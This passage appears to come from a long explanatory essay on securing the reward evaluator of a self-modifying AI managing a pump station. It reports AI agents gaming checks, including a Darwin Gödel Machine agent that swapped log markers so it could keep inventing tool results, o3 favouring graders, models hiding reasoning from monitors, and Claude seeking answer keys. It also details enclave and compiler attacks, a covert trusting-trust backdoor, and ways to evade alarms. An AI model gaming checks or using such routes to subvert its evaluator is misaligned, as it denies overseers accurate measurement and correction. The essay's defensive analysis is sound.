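An earlier version of SGX, for consumer PCs, resisted some of these attacks. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that this version varied its encryption with every write and stopped the processor when it detected altered memory. A Rowhammer flip could therefore halt an evaluator but not change its score. Chuang and colleagues say that Intel gave up these protections on servers to increase the encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. The pump evaluator needs less than one megabyte, so the older design would have suited it better. Intel told the researchers that it can't fix the encryption on existing processors with an update.

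### What the makers promise

Intel and AMD responded to the 2025 attacks by saying that their products were never meant to stop them. Intel (2025) cited its 2021 paper describing these limits and declined to register WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. It maintained this position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said it planned no mitigations, both in its response to Battering RAM, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), and in its response to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

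Chipmakers sometimes provide more protection than they promise. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 against another physical attack, although AMD considered that attack out of scope too. Intel recommends a stronger integrity mode on its newer server processors against attacks like Battering RAM. But De Meulemeester and colleagues found that even this mode would not stop attackers from forging the measurement of their own virtual machine.

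The makers' position is reasonable for a guarded data centre, where few people can reach the memory modules, but not for an unguarded pump station. The mind can't install hardware itself, but it needs only one visit from someone who can. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that TEE.fail takes three minutes and also requires control of the operating system's kernel, which the pump mind already has. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians and tampering with parts in transit among the ways to install an interposer. If the mind orders the station's spare parts, it could order a modified memory module and ask an unsuspecting technician to fit it.

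The engineers could rent a computer in a guarded data centre and let the mind administer only its software. As with the TPM, the office should accept quotes only from that computer's own chip, a measure that Chuang and colleagues say some enclave users are adopting. Otherwise it might send the evaluator's signing key to the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research that tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a network connection and found that none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine. This arrangement adds the guards and the data centre's owner to the trusted computing base.

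### AI evaluations inside enclaves

Researchers have already run AI evaluations in enclaves, for a different purpose. A company may not want an auditor to copy its model, and the auditor may not want the company to see the test questions. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves that keeps both secret:

1. The enclave starts from a published image, creates a key pair and attests to both the image and its public key.
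2. The company and the auditor check the attestation. The company sends its model in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
3. The enclave runs the tests in a sandbox, so that neither the model's code nor the test code can interfere with the rest of the enclave.
4. It publishes one overall result, with an attestation that links it to hashes of the model and the tests.

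Someone who uses the model later can check that its hash matches the hash of the model that passed the audit. This works for a model that stays fixed, but the learner changes the pump mind every night, so Monday's audit wouldn't cover Tuesday's version.

Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They compared an enclave with the same number of processor cores outside an enclave, and with a GPU:

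| Measure | Enclave | Same cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a multiple-choice test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. Most of that gap comes from running a language model on an ordinary processor. The enclave itself reduced the speed by only about 10%, but it more than doubled the cost because Schnabl and colleagues had to rent a larger machine and keep part of it outside the enclave. They expect a version that uses confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times.

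The slow version would be fast enough for a daily score. If the pump evaluator were a model of this size and wrote 500 tokens about each day's work, it would take four and a half minutes and cost three cents a day. But producing a million such scores to train a learner would take more than eight years and cost $29,000 on one enclave, compared with 29 days and $600 on the GPU.

To fit the model into the enclave's memory, Schnabl and colleagues stored its parameters less precisely, which accounts for part of the drop in accuracy. A reward evaluator compressed to fit in an enclave would be harder to tamper with but might make more mistakes for the mind to exploit.

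Their threat model covers attackers who control the host or have physical access, but not those who block the service, as the pump mind could. They relied on memory encryption to keep physical attackers out. TEE.fail, published later that year, undermined that protection for TDX and SEV-SNP, the two alternatives to Amazon's enclaves that they name.

Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same audit on several makers' enclaves, so that people can choose which attestation to trust. The pump engineers could go further and have the learner accept a score only when an Intel enclave and an AMD enclave both sign it. The mind would then have to break both to forge a score. Each enclave would need its own signing key, because breaking either one would expose a shared key. Both would still have to store any secret inspection schedule, so adding a second enclave would give the mind another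 way to learn it.

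## Inputs, reward signal and learning rule: what a locked evaluator leaves exposed

Suppose the evaluator's code never changes and runs on a computer that the mind can't alter. The mind can still score 1 on a day without repairs if it controls the flow records. It can also receive an accurate score of 0.2 and stop that score from affecting its behaviour. The engineers could protect the records by cutting the mind off from everything that affects the reward, but then the reward would be useless.

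### Why complete isolation defeats the purpose

Kenneth Biba set out rules for protecting integrity in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a study for the US Air Force. He gave each piece of data an integrity level according to how much damage sabotage of it could do, and each program a level according to how far the Air Force trusted its user. His strict policy has two main rules for a program $s$ and a piece of data $o$, where $i$ is the level:

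$$
\begin{aligned}
s \text{ may write to } o &\text{ only if } i(o)\le i(s)\\
s \text{ may read } o &\text{ only if } i(s)\le i(o)
\end{aligned}
$$

The write rule blocks direct tampering, much as the access matrix did. The read rule is needed because a sound program that relies on bad data can do as much harm as a bad program. Any program $s$ that reads $A$ and then writes to $B$ must satisfy $i(B)\le i(s)\le i(A)$. Information therefore can never reach a higher integrity level than it started from, however many programs pass it on.

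If the mind has level 1, the water in the pipes has level 1 too, because the mind's work changes it. If the evaluator and reward log have level 3, the rules forbid any chain from the water through the meters to the reward log, because it would carry information from level 1 to level 3. The evaluator could then read the engineers' settings but nothing that depended on the mind's work.

Biba also described two looser policies. Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the lowest thing it has read. The pump evaluator would drop to level 1 when it read the day's flow, and could then no longer write the score. Under the ring policy, a program may read anything and keep its level, but it must check that its inputs are sound. The pump evaluator needs something like the ring policy, so its protection depends on how good those checks are.

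Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, described isolation without using levels. A group of users $G$ is noninterfering with a user $u$ if nothing that $G$ does affects what $u$ sees. Let $w$ be any sequence of commands from all the users, and $p_G(w)$ the same sequence without the commands from $G$. Noninterference requires that

$$\text{see}_u(w)=\text{see}_u\big(p_G(w)\big)\quad\text{for every } w.$$

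Suppose the learner sees a score of 0.62 if the mind repairs a pump and 0.60 if it doesn't. Noninterference requires these scores to be equal, because the mind's actions must not affect what the learner sees. An evaluator that returned 0.6 every day would satisfy this condition, but the learner would learn nothing from it.

Goguen and Meseguer also define a weaker condition, in which one group can affect another only through a named set of commands. The pump engineers could name the commands that repair and run pumps. Deleting all the mind's other commands from the sequence should then leave the score unchanged. This condition rules out edited logs, borrowed debuggers and Rowhammer. It still allows the mind to pipe the same water past a meter twice, because that takes only ordinary pump commands.

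### Accepting data from the mind

Security researchers call a controlled exception to an integrity rule an endorsement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) says that endorsement "allows selected untrusted data to be treated as trusted for a defined purpose". *Compositional Security for Reentrant Applications* (2021) argues that noninterference is too restrictive, and that explicit endorsement should be the only way to violate it. If the pump evaluator follows this rule, the engineers can list every place where the mind's data enters it.

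The evaluator endorses a claim on the mind's evening repair list by checking it against the flow. If the flow at pump 7 has risen, the evaluator accepts the claimed repair, but only for that day's credit. The check has to use evidence that the mind doesn't control, so comparing the list with the mind's own maintenance diary would add nothing.

The evaluator should also not endorse data that the mind can submit but cannot read, a restriction that *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) calls transparent endorsement. Otherwise the mind could copy an encrypted meter reading from a good week and submit it as evidence in a bad one, without breaking the encryption.

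One endorsement can lead to others. If the evaluator accepts the mind's claim that meter 7 is broken, it may have to accept the mind's estimates of the flow there. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) calls this a cascade and proposes permanently tagging every endorsed value and anything a program computes from it. The evaluator could then reject any further endorsement that relies on a tagged value.

Endorsements that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. In *PerMIT* (2026), a memory design for language-model agents, the user endorses one exact value for one tool, and the endorsement has no expiry date. The design's guarantee doesn't cover later combinations of these values. Over a year, the pump engineers might approve 40 separate requests to leave a pump out of the score while it waits for parts. If none of these exceptions expired, the score would cover no pumps.

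Formal proofs don't show whether an endorsement was wise. *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (2011) measures how much control an attacker has, but excludes attacks that the program has endorsed. A proof of this kind could show that the mind affects the score only through endorsed values, but not how much harm the mind could do through them.

The check is hardest to write when the evaluator is a language model that reads the mind's reports. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes a condition called judgment integrity, under which a decision may depend only on the parts of untrusted data that matter to the task. If two reports describe the same repairs and one also contains a request for full marks, both should get the same score. This is noninterference applied only to the irrelevant parts of the report. The engineers can test for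 judgment integrity by rewording old reports and scoring them again, but they can't try every wording.

They can also limit the language model's actions after it reads a report. *SPA* (2026) describes a system called FIDES, which combines the labels of everything a model has read and checks each later action against the combined label. This is close to Biba's low-water mark. At the pump station, a model that had read the mind's report could still return a score but couldn't adjust the calibration factor.

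### How a self-editing agent removed its evaluator's evidence

An evaluator can't distinguish a false record from a true one if both arrive in the right form. A mind that hosts an enclave could withhold signed readings, and if it controlled the pipes, it could make a working meter give misleading readings. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-editing coding agent whose missing log markers came up earlier, shows how easily this can happen in software.

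*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one coding agent whose language model stays fixed. Agents write modified versions of themselves, the system tests each version on coding tasks, and higher-scoring versions are more likely to become parents of the next. Over 80 iterations, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%.

In a separate experiment, the researchers used the system to stop the agent from inventing tool results. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a test command and a list of passing tests without running anything. The researchers had the agent's code add markers to the log whenever a tool actually ran. If the checker found those markers in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call.

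Each agent did three tasks. It could score up to 1 on a task for avoiding hallucination, and up to 2 if it also used tools in every call to the model. Over 150 iterations, one version reached an average of 1.67 without evading the checker. Its ancestors had tried methods such as deleting invented tool results from the text. Another version got a perfect 2.0 after two modifications by replacing the markers the checker looked for with a different log format, so the model could go on inventing results undetected.

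The checker never changed, but the agent could edit the code that produced the checker's evidence. A comment in the new code describes the change as using a "structured format instead of text markers", and a human reviewer might well have approved it as routine tidying. As with EURISKO's H59, the edit needn't have been a deliberate attempt to cheat.

The checker also failed open, because it counted missing markers as good behaviour. A program outside the agent could have run the tools, written the log and counted the calls. The checker could then have given a score of 0 to any version whose log had fewer markers than calls. The program that reads the meters at the pump station should also be out of the mind's reach.

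### When the evaluator reads the mind's own concepts

Flow is easy to measure, but the engineers may care more about whether every household has enough water. The mind's model of the town might give the best estimate of this. Suppose the evaluator reads that estimate directly from the mind's neural network and turns it into a score. The mind's learning then determines what the number means, even though the evaluator's code is locked.

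Herd, Read and colleagues, in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, distinguish changes in what an agent values from changes in how it represents the world. Either can happen by accident or on purpose:

| What changes | Through ordinary learning | Deliberately |
|---|---|---|
| The motivation system | Motivation drift | Motivation hacking |
| The agent's picture of the world | Representation drift | Representation hacking |

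Rewriting the evaluator to return 1 is motivation hacking. As an example of representation hacking, Herd and colleagues imagine an agent that values fluffy bunnies and decides to simulate them because real ones are more trouble to keep. Locking the evaluator would not stop the pump mind from training its model of the town on simulated households with full tanks until the estimate stayed high. It also would not stop the mind from drifting to a high estimate by accident, if a long drought taught it to count 30 litres a day as enough instead of 100.

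The change is more drastic when the mind replaces its whole model of the world. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in a 2011 paper. An agent's goal may refer to things in its old model that have no clear counterpart in the new one. The pump mind might start with a list of 40 pumps, each working or broken, and later switch to a map of continuously varying pressures. An evaluator that reads the old entry for pump 7 would then get no value, or a number that means something else.

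De Blanc considers matching old states with new ones so that both models predict similar results from the same actions, then transferring the values from the old states to the new. This works only if past behaviour identifies the right match. If all metered water has always reached the town, "water past the meter" and "water delivered" fit the old data equally well. A mind that chose its own match could pick the meaning that was easier to satisfy.

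Herd and colleagues discuss a rule from Everitt and Hutter that forbids a mind from taking actions it expects to shift its own beliefs in a particular direction. Suppose the mind believes that 60% of households have enough water. An honest inspection might raise or lower this figure, but the mind can't expect it to do either on average. Training on simulated full tanks would predictably raise it, so the rule forbids that. The rule has to allow for real changes in the town, because repairs should predictably raise the figure too. Herd and colleagues think such rules could work but worry that their complexity would add risk. A mind that can edit itself could also delete the rule.

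The pump engineers could instead give the evaluator a frozen copy of the mind's town model. The mind couldn't alter the copy, but it wouldn't include houses built later. Before replacing it with a newer version, the engineers could check that version by visiting 200 streets. A version that was wrong about 5% of streets would almost certainly show at least one error, but one that was wrong about 1% would have about a 13% chance of showing none. The engineers should choose the streets at random after the mind hands over the new version, or the mind could make it accurate only where they will look.

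### A fixed evaluator in the brain

In a 2022 series of essays on brain-like AI, Steven Byrnes argues that human brains face a similar problem. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and starts without knowledge of the world. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely built by genes and issues rewards. But genes can't specify where in the cortex a person will store the idea of a debt or a job interview, so the steering subsystem can't read such ideas directly.

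In Byrnes's account, the steering subsystem relies on learned predictors that he calls thought assessors. Each one takes the current thought as input and predicts a signal from the steering subsystem, such as the one that makes the mouth water. When sugar reaches the tongue, the steering subsystem uses that evidence to correct the predictor. When it has no better evidence than the prediction, it may send the predicted signal, and the predictor then gets no correction.

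This resembles endorsement with later checks. It handles changing concepts well because the predictors keep learning, but it works less well for thoughts that can't be checked against any innate sense. The pump engineers could copy it by letting the evaluator use the mind's estimate every day and correcting that estimate against tank gauges in 20 randomly chosen houses each week.

The comparison with the brain gives limited reassurance about a mind that can edit itself. Byrnes's account is a hypothesis about how the brain works, and people can't rewrite their own brainstems. Herd and colleagues note that most people don't put euphoric drugs above everything else, but also that existing drugs don't stay rewarding in the long term. An artificial mind that could edit its reward system would have the equivalent of a drug that does. Herd and colleagues also cite the popularity of video games as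 weak evidence that people are drawn to representation hacking.

Herd and colleagues conclude that fixed goals make motivation hacking less likely but can lose their meaning as the agent learns. Values that can spread to new concepts, as people's do, survive such changes better. Their example is a Christian who loses their faith but still believes in helping the poor. But the same flexibility lets values drift and spread to simulations of what the agent once wanted.

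### The reward on its way to the learner

Signing and dating each score stops the mind from forging one or reusing an old one. But the learner also needs a record of what the mind did that day, because the learner uses the score to make the recorded behaviour more or less likely. If the mind supplies the record, it can attach a genuine score to the wrong behaviour. In EURISKO, the rule H59 benefited from the same weakness when it put its name on other rules' discoveries.

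Suppose the mind earns 0.9 on half of its days and 0.3 on the other half. If it swaps the records of good and bad days, the learner will strengthen what the mind did on the bad days. The average score in the log is still 0.6 and every signature is valid, so engineers who check only those will not notice the swap.

To prevent this, a small program between the mind and the pumps could record each command. The evaluator would then sign the score together with the day's number and a hash of that record. The learner would reject any score whose hash didn't match the record, and any day it had already processed. If the mind is a neural network, the record also has to include the network's inputs, so that the learner can reconstruct the computations that led to each command.

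### A learner that ignores the reward

The mind can let a true score reach the learner and still make it useless. Many learners of this kind use an update like

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\alpha\,(R-b)\,g.$$

Here $\theta$ is the mind's parameters, $R$ is the day's reward and $b$ is the usual reward. Moving the parameters in the direction $g$ makes the day's actions more likely, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far they move. If the mind sets $\alpha$ to 0, the parameters don't change. If it sets $b$ equal to each day's reward, the bracket is always 0, so the learner runs every night without effect. If it makes $\alpha$ negative, the learner makes good work less likely.

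The engineers therefore have to protect the learner's settings and stored averages as well as its code. They could run the learner on a separate computer and have the supervisor program load the new parameters into the mind each morning. The mind could still write notes or code that override those parameters. MITRE's report classes self-modifying code as an internal threat and leaves such threats to program verification, because access controls generally can't deal with them.

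To test whether the reward still has any effect, the engineers could train two copies of the mind for 30 nights, one with the usual scores and one with extra reward for a harmless habit, such as starting its rounds at pump 12. If neither copy's behaviour changes, the learner or the mind is probably ignoring the reward. This is the opposite of testing for noninterference, because the engineers want one part of the system to affect another. A mind that recognised the test could respond to the reward only during the test.

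Even a fully protected learner can strengthen only behavior the mind tries. If the mind never repairs pumps at night, the learner can't learn that night repairs score better. A mind that wanted to keep a habit could avoid trying the alternatives, without writing to anything outside its own memory.

### The cost of locking each part

The engineers have now locked the evaluator, the meter program, the command record, the learner and the copy of the town model. The mind can't tamper with these parts, but it can't improve them either. How serious this drawback is depends on the part.

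Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, provide some measurements. Their system extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a fixed, handwritten procedure told each agent what to improve. In the new system, agents can also rewrite the procedure that produces their next modifications. The boundary looks like this:

| Agents can edit | Fixed |
|---|---|
| Prompts, tools and the handling of answers | Evaluator and task data |
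| Memory and logging | Underlying language model |
| Error handling and order of operations | Number of iterations |
| Procedure for modifying themselves | Rule for choosing which versions to build on |

Agents can still edit their own logs, but the main tests score their answers or a simulated robot's performance, so deleting a marker from a log would gain them nothing.

Agents scored much higher when they could edit the self-modification procedure. The researchers had agents predict which papers a conference would accept and design rewards for training a robot, and ran each version of the system five times, for 100 iterations each time. Unlocking the procedure raised the median test score from 0 to 0.710 for paper predictions and from 0.213 to 0.372 for robot rewards. Part of the gap for papers comes from formatting, because the starting agent scored 0 for giving answers in the wrong form.

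Unlocking the rule for choosing versions showed no such benefit. This rule is roughly equivalent to the pump station's learner because it determines how scores affect later behaviour. In a separate experiment, the newest agent could rewrite the rule, which initially chose versions at random. The average test score over both tasks was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with a fixed rule written by the researchers. The differences weren't statistically significant. An agent could have written a rule that favoured its own descendants, but the rules agents wrote were mostly standard ways of balancing successful versions against less explored ones. On this evidence, locking the learner reduces performance less than locking the procedure for self-modification.

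Locking the evaluator creates a different problem, because the evaluator stays the same while the mind gets better at exploiting its flaws. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studied agents that repeatedly optimised programs against a public set of tests, while the researchers kept a more realistic set hidden. In 73.8% of runs on one benchmark and 46.8% on another, the public score improved but the hidden one didn't. The share of such runs rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Having the agents criticise their own work reduced the problem in some settings and made it worse in others. The pump evaluator will need updates for the same reason, and the mind may know best how to improve it.

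The pump engineers can estimate when locking the learner is worthwhile. Suppose the mind could write a better learner that would raise its honest average from 0.6 to 0.7 units of real work a day. Over 10,000 days, the town would lose 1,000 units by locking the learner. But leaving it unlocked might let the mind stop working altogether, and the town would then get nothing. The lock is worthwhile if the chance of that is above one in seven, or about 14%. The engineers could recover some of the 1,000 units by testing the mind's proposed learner and installing it themselves, but the mind could then improve only as fast as they could test.

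## An attacker inside the system that learns and helps maintain it

The pump engineers now test the mind's improvements and install the good ones themselves, so over the years the mind will design more and more of the station's software, which few attackers get to do. Security engineers often assume that attackers make few attempts, know little about the system, don't improve much and have no part in building it. These assumptions are all doubtful for a mind that works beside its own evaluator for 27 years.

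### A million attempts

If each attempt on the evaluator succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

Here $(1-q)^n$ is the chance that every attempt fails. If $q$ is one in a million, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one of a million attempts succeeds is about 63%. At 100 attempts a day, the pump mind would make a million in its 10,000 days. A thousand copies of the mind, each working at a different station and sharing what they learned, would need only ten days. When the mind weighs gain against penalty, as in the earlier break-even calculation, it should therefore use the chance of success for the whole campaign.

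Real attempts are rarely independent. If there is a 5% chance that the station's kernel has any flaw the mind could ever find, the mind's overall chance of success can't exceed 5%, however often it tries. But a systematic search does better than the formula predicts. If a six-digit code protects the repair mode, a million random guesses have a 63% chance of finding it, while trying every code in order always finds it.

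Detection changes the result much more. If alarms catch each failed attempt with probability $d$, and the engineers then shut the mind down for good, its chance of ever succeeding is

$$\frac{q}{q+(1-q)\,d}.$$

With $q$ still at one in a million, an alarm that catches only 1% of failed attempts reduces the mind's chance of success to about one in 10,000 if the engineers shut it down permanently at the first alarm. The mind then gets only about 100 attempts on average. If the engineers instead suspend it for a week after each alarm, it can make about 125,000 attempts in 10,000 days, and its chance is about 12%. The engineers may well prefer suspension, because an ordinary bug in the mind's code could also set off the alarm. If that happened once a year, a strict shutdown rule would soon leave the town without anyone to repair its pumps.

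The alarms also count only attempts on the real system. Linux and seL4 are public, so the mind could run a copy of the kernel in its own memory and attack it, and failed attacks there would not set off the alarms. The engineers can limit the mind's spare computing time and keep the station's exact settings secret, but the first attack they have a chance to detect may be one the mind has already practised.

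### How training reinforces an accident

The learner can make attacks more frequent even if the mind never plans one. Suppose the mind accidentally sends a malformed report about once in 1,000 days, which triggers an unknown bug and makes the evaluator return 1. The learner then makes such reports more likely. The first accident takes 1,000 days on average. If each accident doubles the odds of another, the second takes about 500 more days and the third about 250 more. After ten accidents, around day 2,000, the mind sends the malformed report on about half of all days.

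In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) calls this effect "almost tautologically true" and cites some evidence of it from the training of Alibaba's Qwen models. The review also describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, trained OpenAI's model o3 further and tested what it did when its instructions conflicted with what it believed the grader would reward. It strongly favoured the grader, and more so as training continued.

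Telling agents not to cheat does little to stop them. In tests that METR reported in 2025, agents cheated on 80% of attempts at one task. The rate was also 80% when the prompt asked them not to cheat, 70% when it asked them not to "reward hack", and 95% when it asked them to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. Blocking one way to cheat may just lead agents to try another. When the Qwen team blocked certain commands for reaching the code-hosting site GitHub, agents tried other commands. Some agents have left their test environments to search for answers.

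Rogero finds that studies disagree on whether more capable models cheat more often, although the exploits have become more elaborate. Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat in training became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced this other misbehavior, though nobody understands well why this works, and later research found gaps.

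Training against an alarm can make the alarm less useful. Suppose the pump mind has two methods of tampering, one that the alarm catches half the time and one that it catches 1% of the time. If every alarm brings a score of 0, the learner will suppress the first method much faster than the second. Rogero describes a similar result with models that write out their reasoning. When researchers used a monitor of that reasoning as part of the training signal, models could learn to hide their intentions and keep cheating.

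The engineers can't just leave alarm days out of training, for the same reason that they can't leave out days when the evaluator crashes. It seems better to keep at least one detector whose results go only to people, because the learner can't train the mind to evade a detector that never affects the score.

### What the scores reveal

The engineers might try to hide the evaluator's contents from the mind. Suppose it combines 20 measurements, each with a weight stored in 10 bits. The weights hold 200 bits in total, so there are $2^{200}$ possible evaluators. An answer of $b$ bits has at most $2^b$ values, and $k$ such answers can distinguish at most $2^{kb}$ evaluators. To be sure of identifying the right one, the mind needs

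$$kb \ge 200.$$

That means at least 200 queries if each answer is only pass or fail, and at least 20 if each answer has 10 bits. The station's daily score has 101 possible values, from 0.00 to 1.00, so the mind would need at least 31 days.

A mind that could choose the measurements freely might reach these minimums. With 10-bit answers, it could set one measurement to 1 and the rest to 0, read off that weight, and repeat this for the other 19. With pass-or-fail answers, it could find each weight by halving the range of possible values ten times. A real station doesn't allow this much control, and noise in the measurements would slow the mind down further. But the mind doesn't need all 200 bits, because it can benefit as soon as it finds one weight that the engineers set too high.

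Coarser or less frequent scores would slow the leak, but also the mind's training. Sending the scores only to the learner wouldn't stop the leak, because the learner encodes what they reveal in the mind's parameters.

A mind can also learn about its evaluator from other sources. Rogero reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answer key online. It succeeded in two runs and failed in sixteen.

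Repairs can also reveal the flaws they fix. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes software that analyses a security fix and generates an attack on machines that don't have it yet. Even a rough idea of the flaw may be enough. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw when he knew only roughly what it was about, and who could have exploited it well before the public fix. The pump engineers should therefore install each fix on the evaluator's computer before the mind can see it, and assume that the mind may still find the flaw first.

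An evaluator is safer if it still works when the mind knows almost everything about it. SplitBench came close to meeting this standard. Houlamy and colleagues let attackers read all of its grading code, and none succeeded by exploiting a flaw in SplitBench itself.

### Thompson's compiler

A mind that writes the engineers' tools could change the evaluator without changing a line of its source code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how in a lecture on receiving the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. His example was a compiler. Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so programmers use the old version to compile the source code of the new one. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, builds the attack in three stages:

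1. He starts with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can carry any amount of extra code along with it.
2. He then shows that a compiler can pass on information that its source no longer contains. To make the C compiler accept `\v` as the symbol for a vertical tab, a programmer first writes the character's number, 11, in the source and compiles it. After that, the source can define `\v` simply as `\v`, because the installed compiler supplies the 11.
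3. Finally, he adds two pieces of code to the compiler. One recognises the Unix login program and makes it accept a password that he knows. The other recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both pieces into the new version. He compiles this once, installs the result and deletes both pieces from the source.

Anyone who then compiles the clean source with the installed compiler gets another corrupted compiler. At the pump station, the mind could corrupt the evaluator instead of the login program, making it return 1 after a certain date. The engineers could read all the source code of the evaluator and the compiler and find nothing wrong. Neither attestation nor an enclave would help, because the engineers would have approved the corrupted evaluator.

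Thompson concludes, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." The same attack would work in other programs that process code, and even in microcode, the lowest-level instructions inside a processor. The attack gets harder to detect at each lower level.

In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) describes a weakness of the attack that he calls fragility. If programmers rewrite the login program, the compiler may no longer recognise it, or may insert the extra code into the wrong program and expose the attack. An attacker can guard against this by including many patterns for recognising the program. A mind that maintains the compiler could also update these patterns with every release.

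### Compiling the compiler twice

Wheeler's defence develops an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998. It needs a second compiler, unrelated to the suspect one. For a compiler that normally compiles itself, the engineers would do the following:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result is a new compiler, called stage 1.
2. Use stage 1 to compile the same source code again. The result is stage 2.
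3. Compare stage 2 with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

Let $s$ be the source code, $A$ the suspect compiler and $T$ the second compiler, and write $c(s,X)$ for the result of compiling $s$ with $X$. The suspect passes if

$$c\big(s,\,c(s,T)\big)=A.$$

Stage 1 and the suspect usually contain different machine code, because different compilers produced them. But if both are faithful translations of the same source, they produce identical output when they compile that source. If the suspect has hidden code that isn't in the source, stage 2 won't have it and won't match the suspect. Compiling the source with the suspect alone isn't enough, because Thompson's compiler reproduces its hidden code exactly.

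The compiler must be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. Wheeler formally proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler that contained malicious code.

To evade the test, an attacker also has to corrupt the second compiler so that it affects the result in the same way. Defenders can choose that compiler after the attack, or even write a new one. Wheeler points out that this reverses the usual situation in security, because the attacker has to subvert many compilers and the defender has to protect only one.

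The pump engineers would lose this advantage if the mind maintained both compilers or the program that compares them. To avoid this, they could use a compiler from before the mind existed, on a computer that the mind has never maintained. A slow compiler would be acceptable, since they would rarely need it. They should also use that computer to read the suspect compiler directly from its disk, because a corrupted operating system could show them a clean file and run a different one.

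Passing the diverse double-compiling test shows only that a compiler matches its source code. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives the example of a Microsoft compiler that, in 2016, turned out to be adding calls for collecting usage data to people's programs. The test would not typically detect that. If the mind wrote the compiler's source, someone still has to read it, and a full-sized compiler can have millions of lines.

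### Chips and trained evaluators

The problem is harder if the mind helps design the pump station's processors. Wheeler's website describes A2, a sabotaged processor that University of Michigan researchers demonstrated in 2016. The attack can need as little as one extra logic gate, which a single employee at a chip factory could add and which acts only after an unlikely sequence of events. If such a gate switched the station's processor into privileged mode, the mind could bypass the page tables despite the seL4 proofs.

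Wheeler thinks his method could work for chips in principle, but comparing two chips is much harder than comparing two files. Real chips have small defects, so even two good ones differ. Manufacturers also change layouts, and contracts forbid the designers to see the changes. Even if one chip passes, another made in the same factory at the same time may not be safe. An X-ray technique reported in 2019 may eventually let designers check a finished chip without damaging it.

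A trained reward model has no readable source code to compare it with. Rogero describes a harmless case of a trait passing from one generation of models to the next. A reward model that OpenAI built to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used those models' outputs to train further models, which became fixated on goblins too. If the pump mind writes training examples for its next evaluator, it could pass on a preference for its own habits in the same way, intentionally or not.

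The engineers could train a second reward model on data that the mind never touched, and compare its scores with the first model's. Even without tampering, the two models would sometimes disagree, so a difference would only be a reason to investigate.

### Yampolskiy's three objections

Yampolskiy thinks hiding or hardwiring the reward function will probably work for minds less capable than people. Citing Yudkowsky, he gives three reasons it is likely to backfire with a superintelligent mind.

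One drawback is that a mind without access to its reward function may be less capable than an unrestricted mind. Blocking access to the evaluator seems to reduce capability only slightly. The pump mind doesn't have to edit its evaluator to repair pumps, and the self-modifying agents in the *Hyperagents* experiments improved a great deal while their evaluators stayed fixed. The engineers will lose some time whenever the evaluator needs a correction.

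Yampolskiy also expects a superintelligent mind to hack any security mechanism or get access through a third party. "Any" is too strong, because some mechanisms may have no flaw that the mind can find in the time it has. But where nobody has proved that a mechanism has no flaw, his expectation is reasonable, because repeated attempts raise the chance of finding one. The third-party route is also a concern, since the engineers can change the reward code.

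His remaining objection is that a mind that realises its designers have deliberately restricted its access may try to influence them by any means necessary. This matters only if the mind wants access, but the restriction would be hard to hide from a mind that did. Requiring several approvals helps less over the years if all the approvers come to rely on the mind's reports and tools. Of his objections, this one seems the hardest to answer for the pump station.

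Yampolskiy also considers letting the mind edit its reward function temporarily, with an automatic reset soon afterwards. He rejects this because the mind could make one temporary edit after another.

### Can anyone secure a computer that runs a mind?

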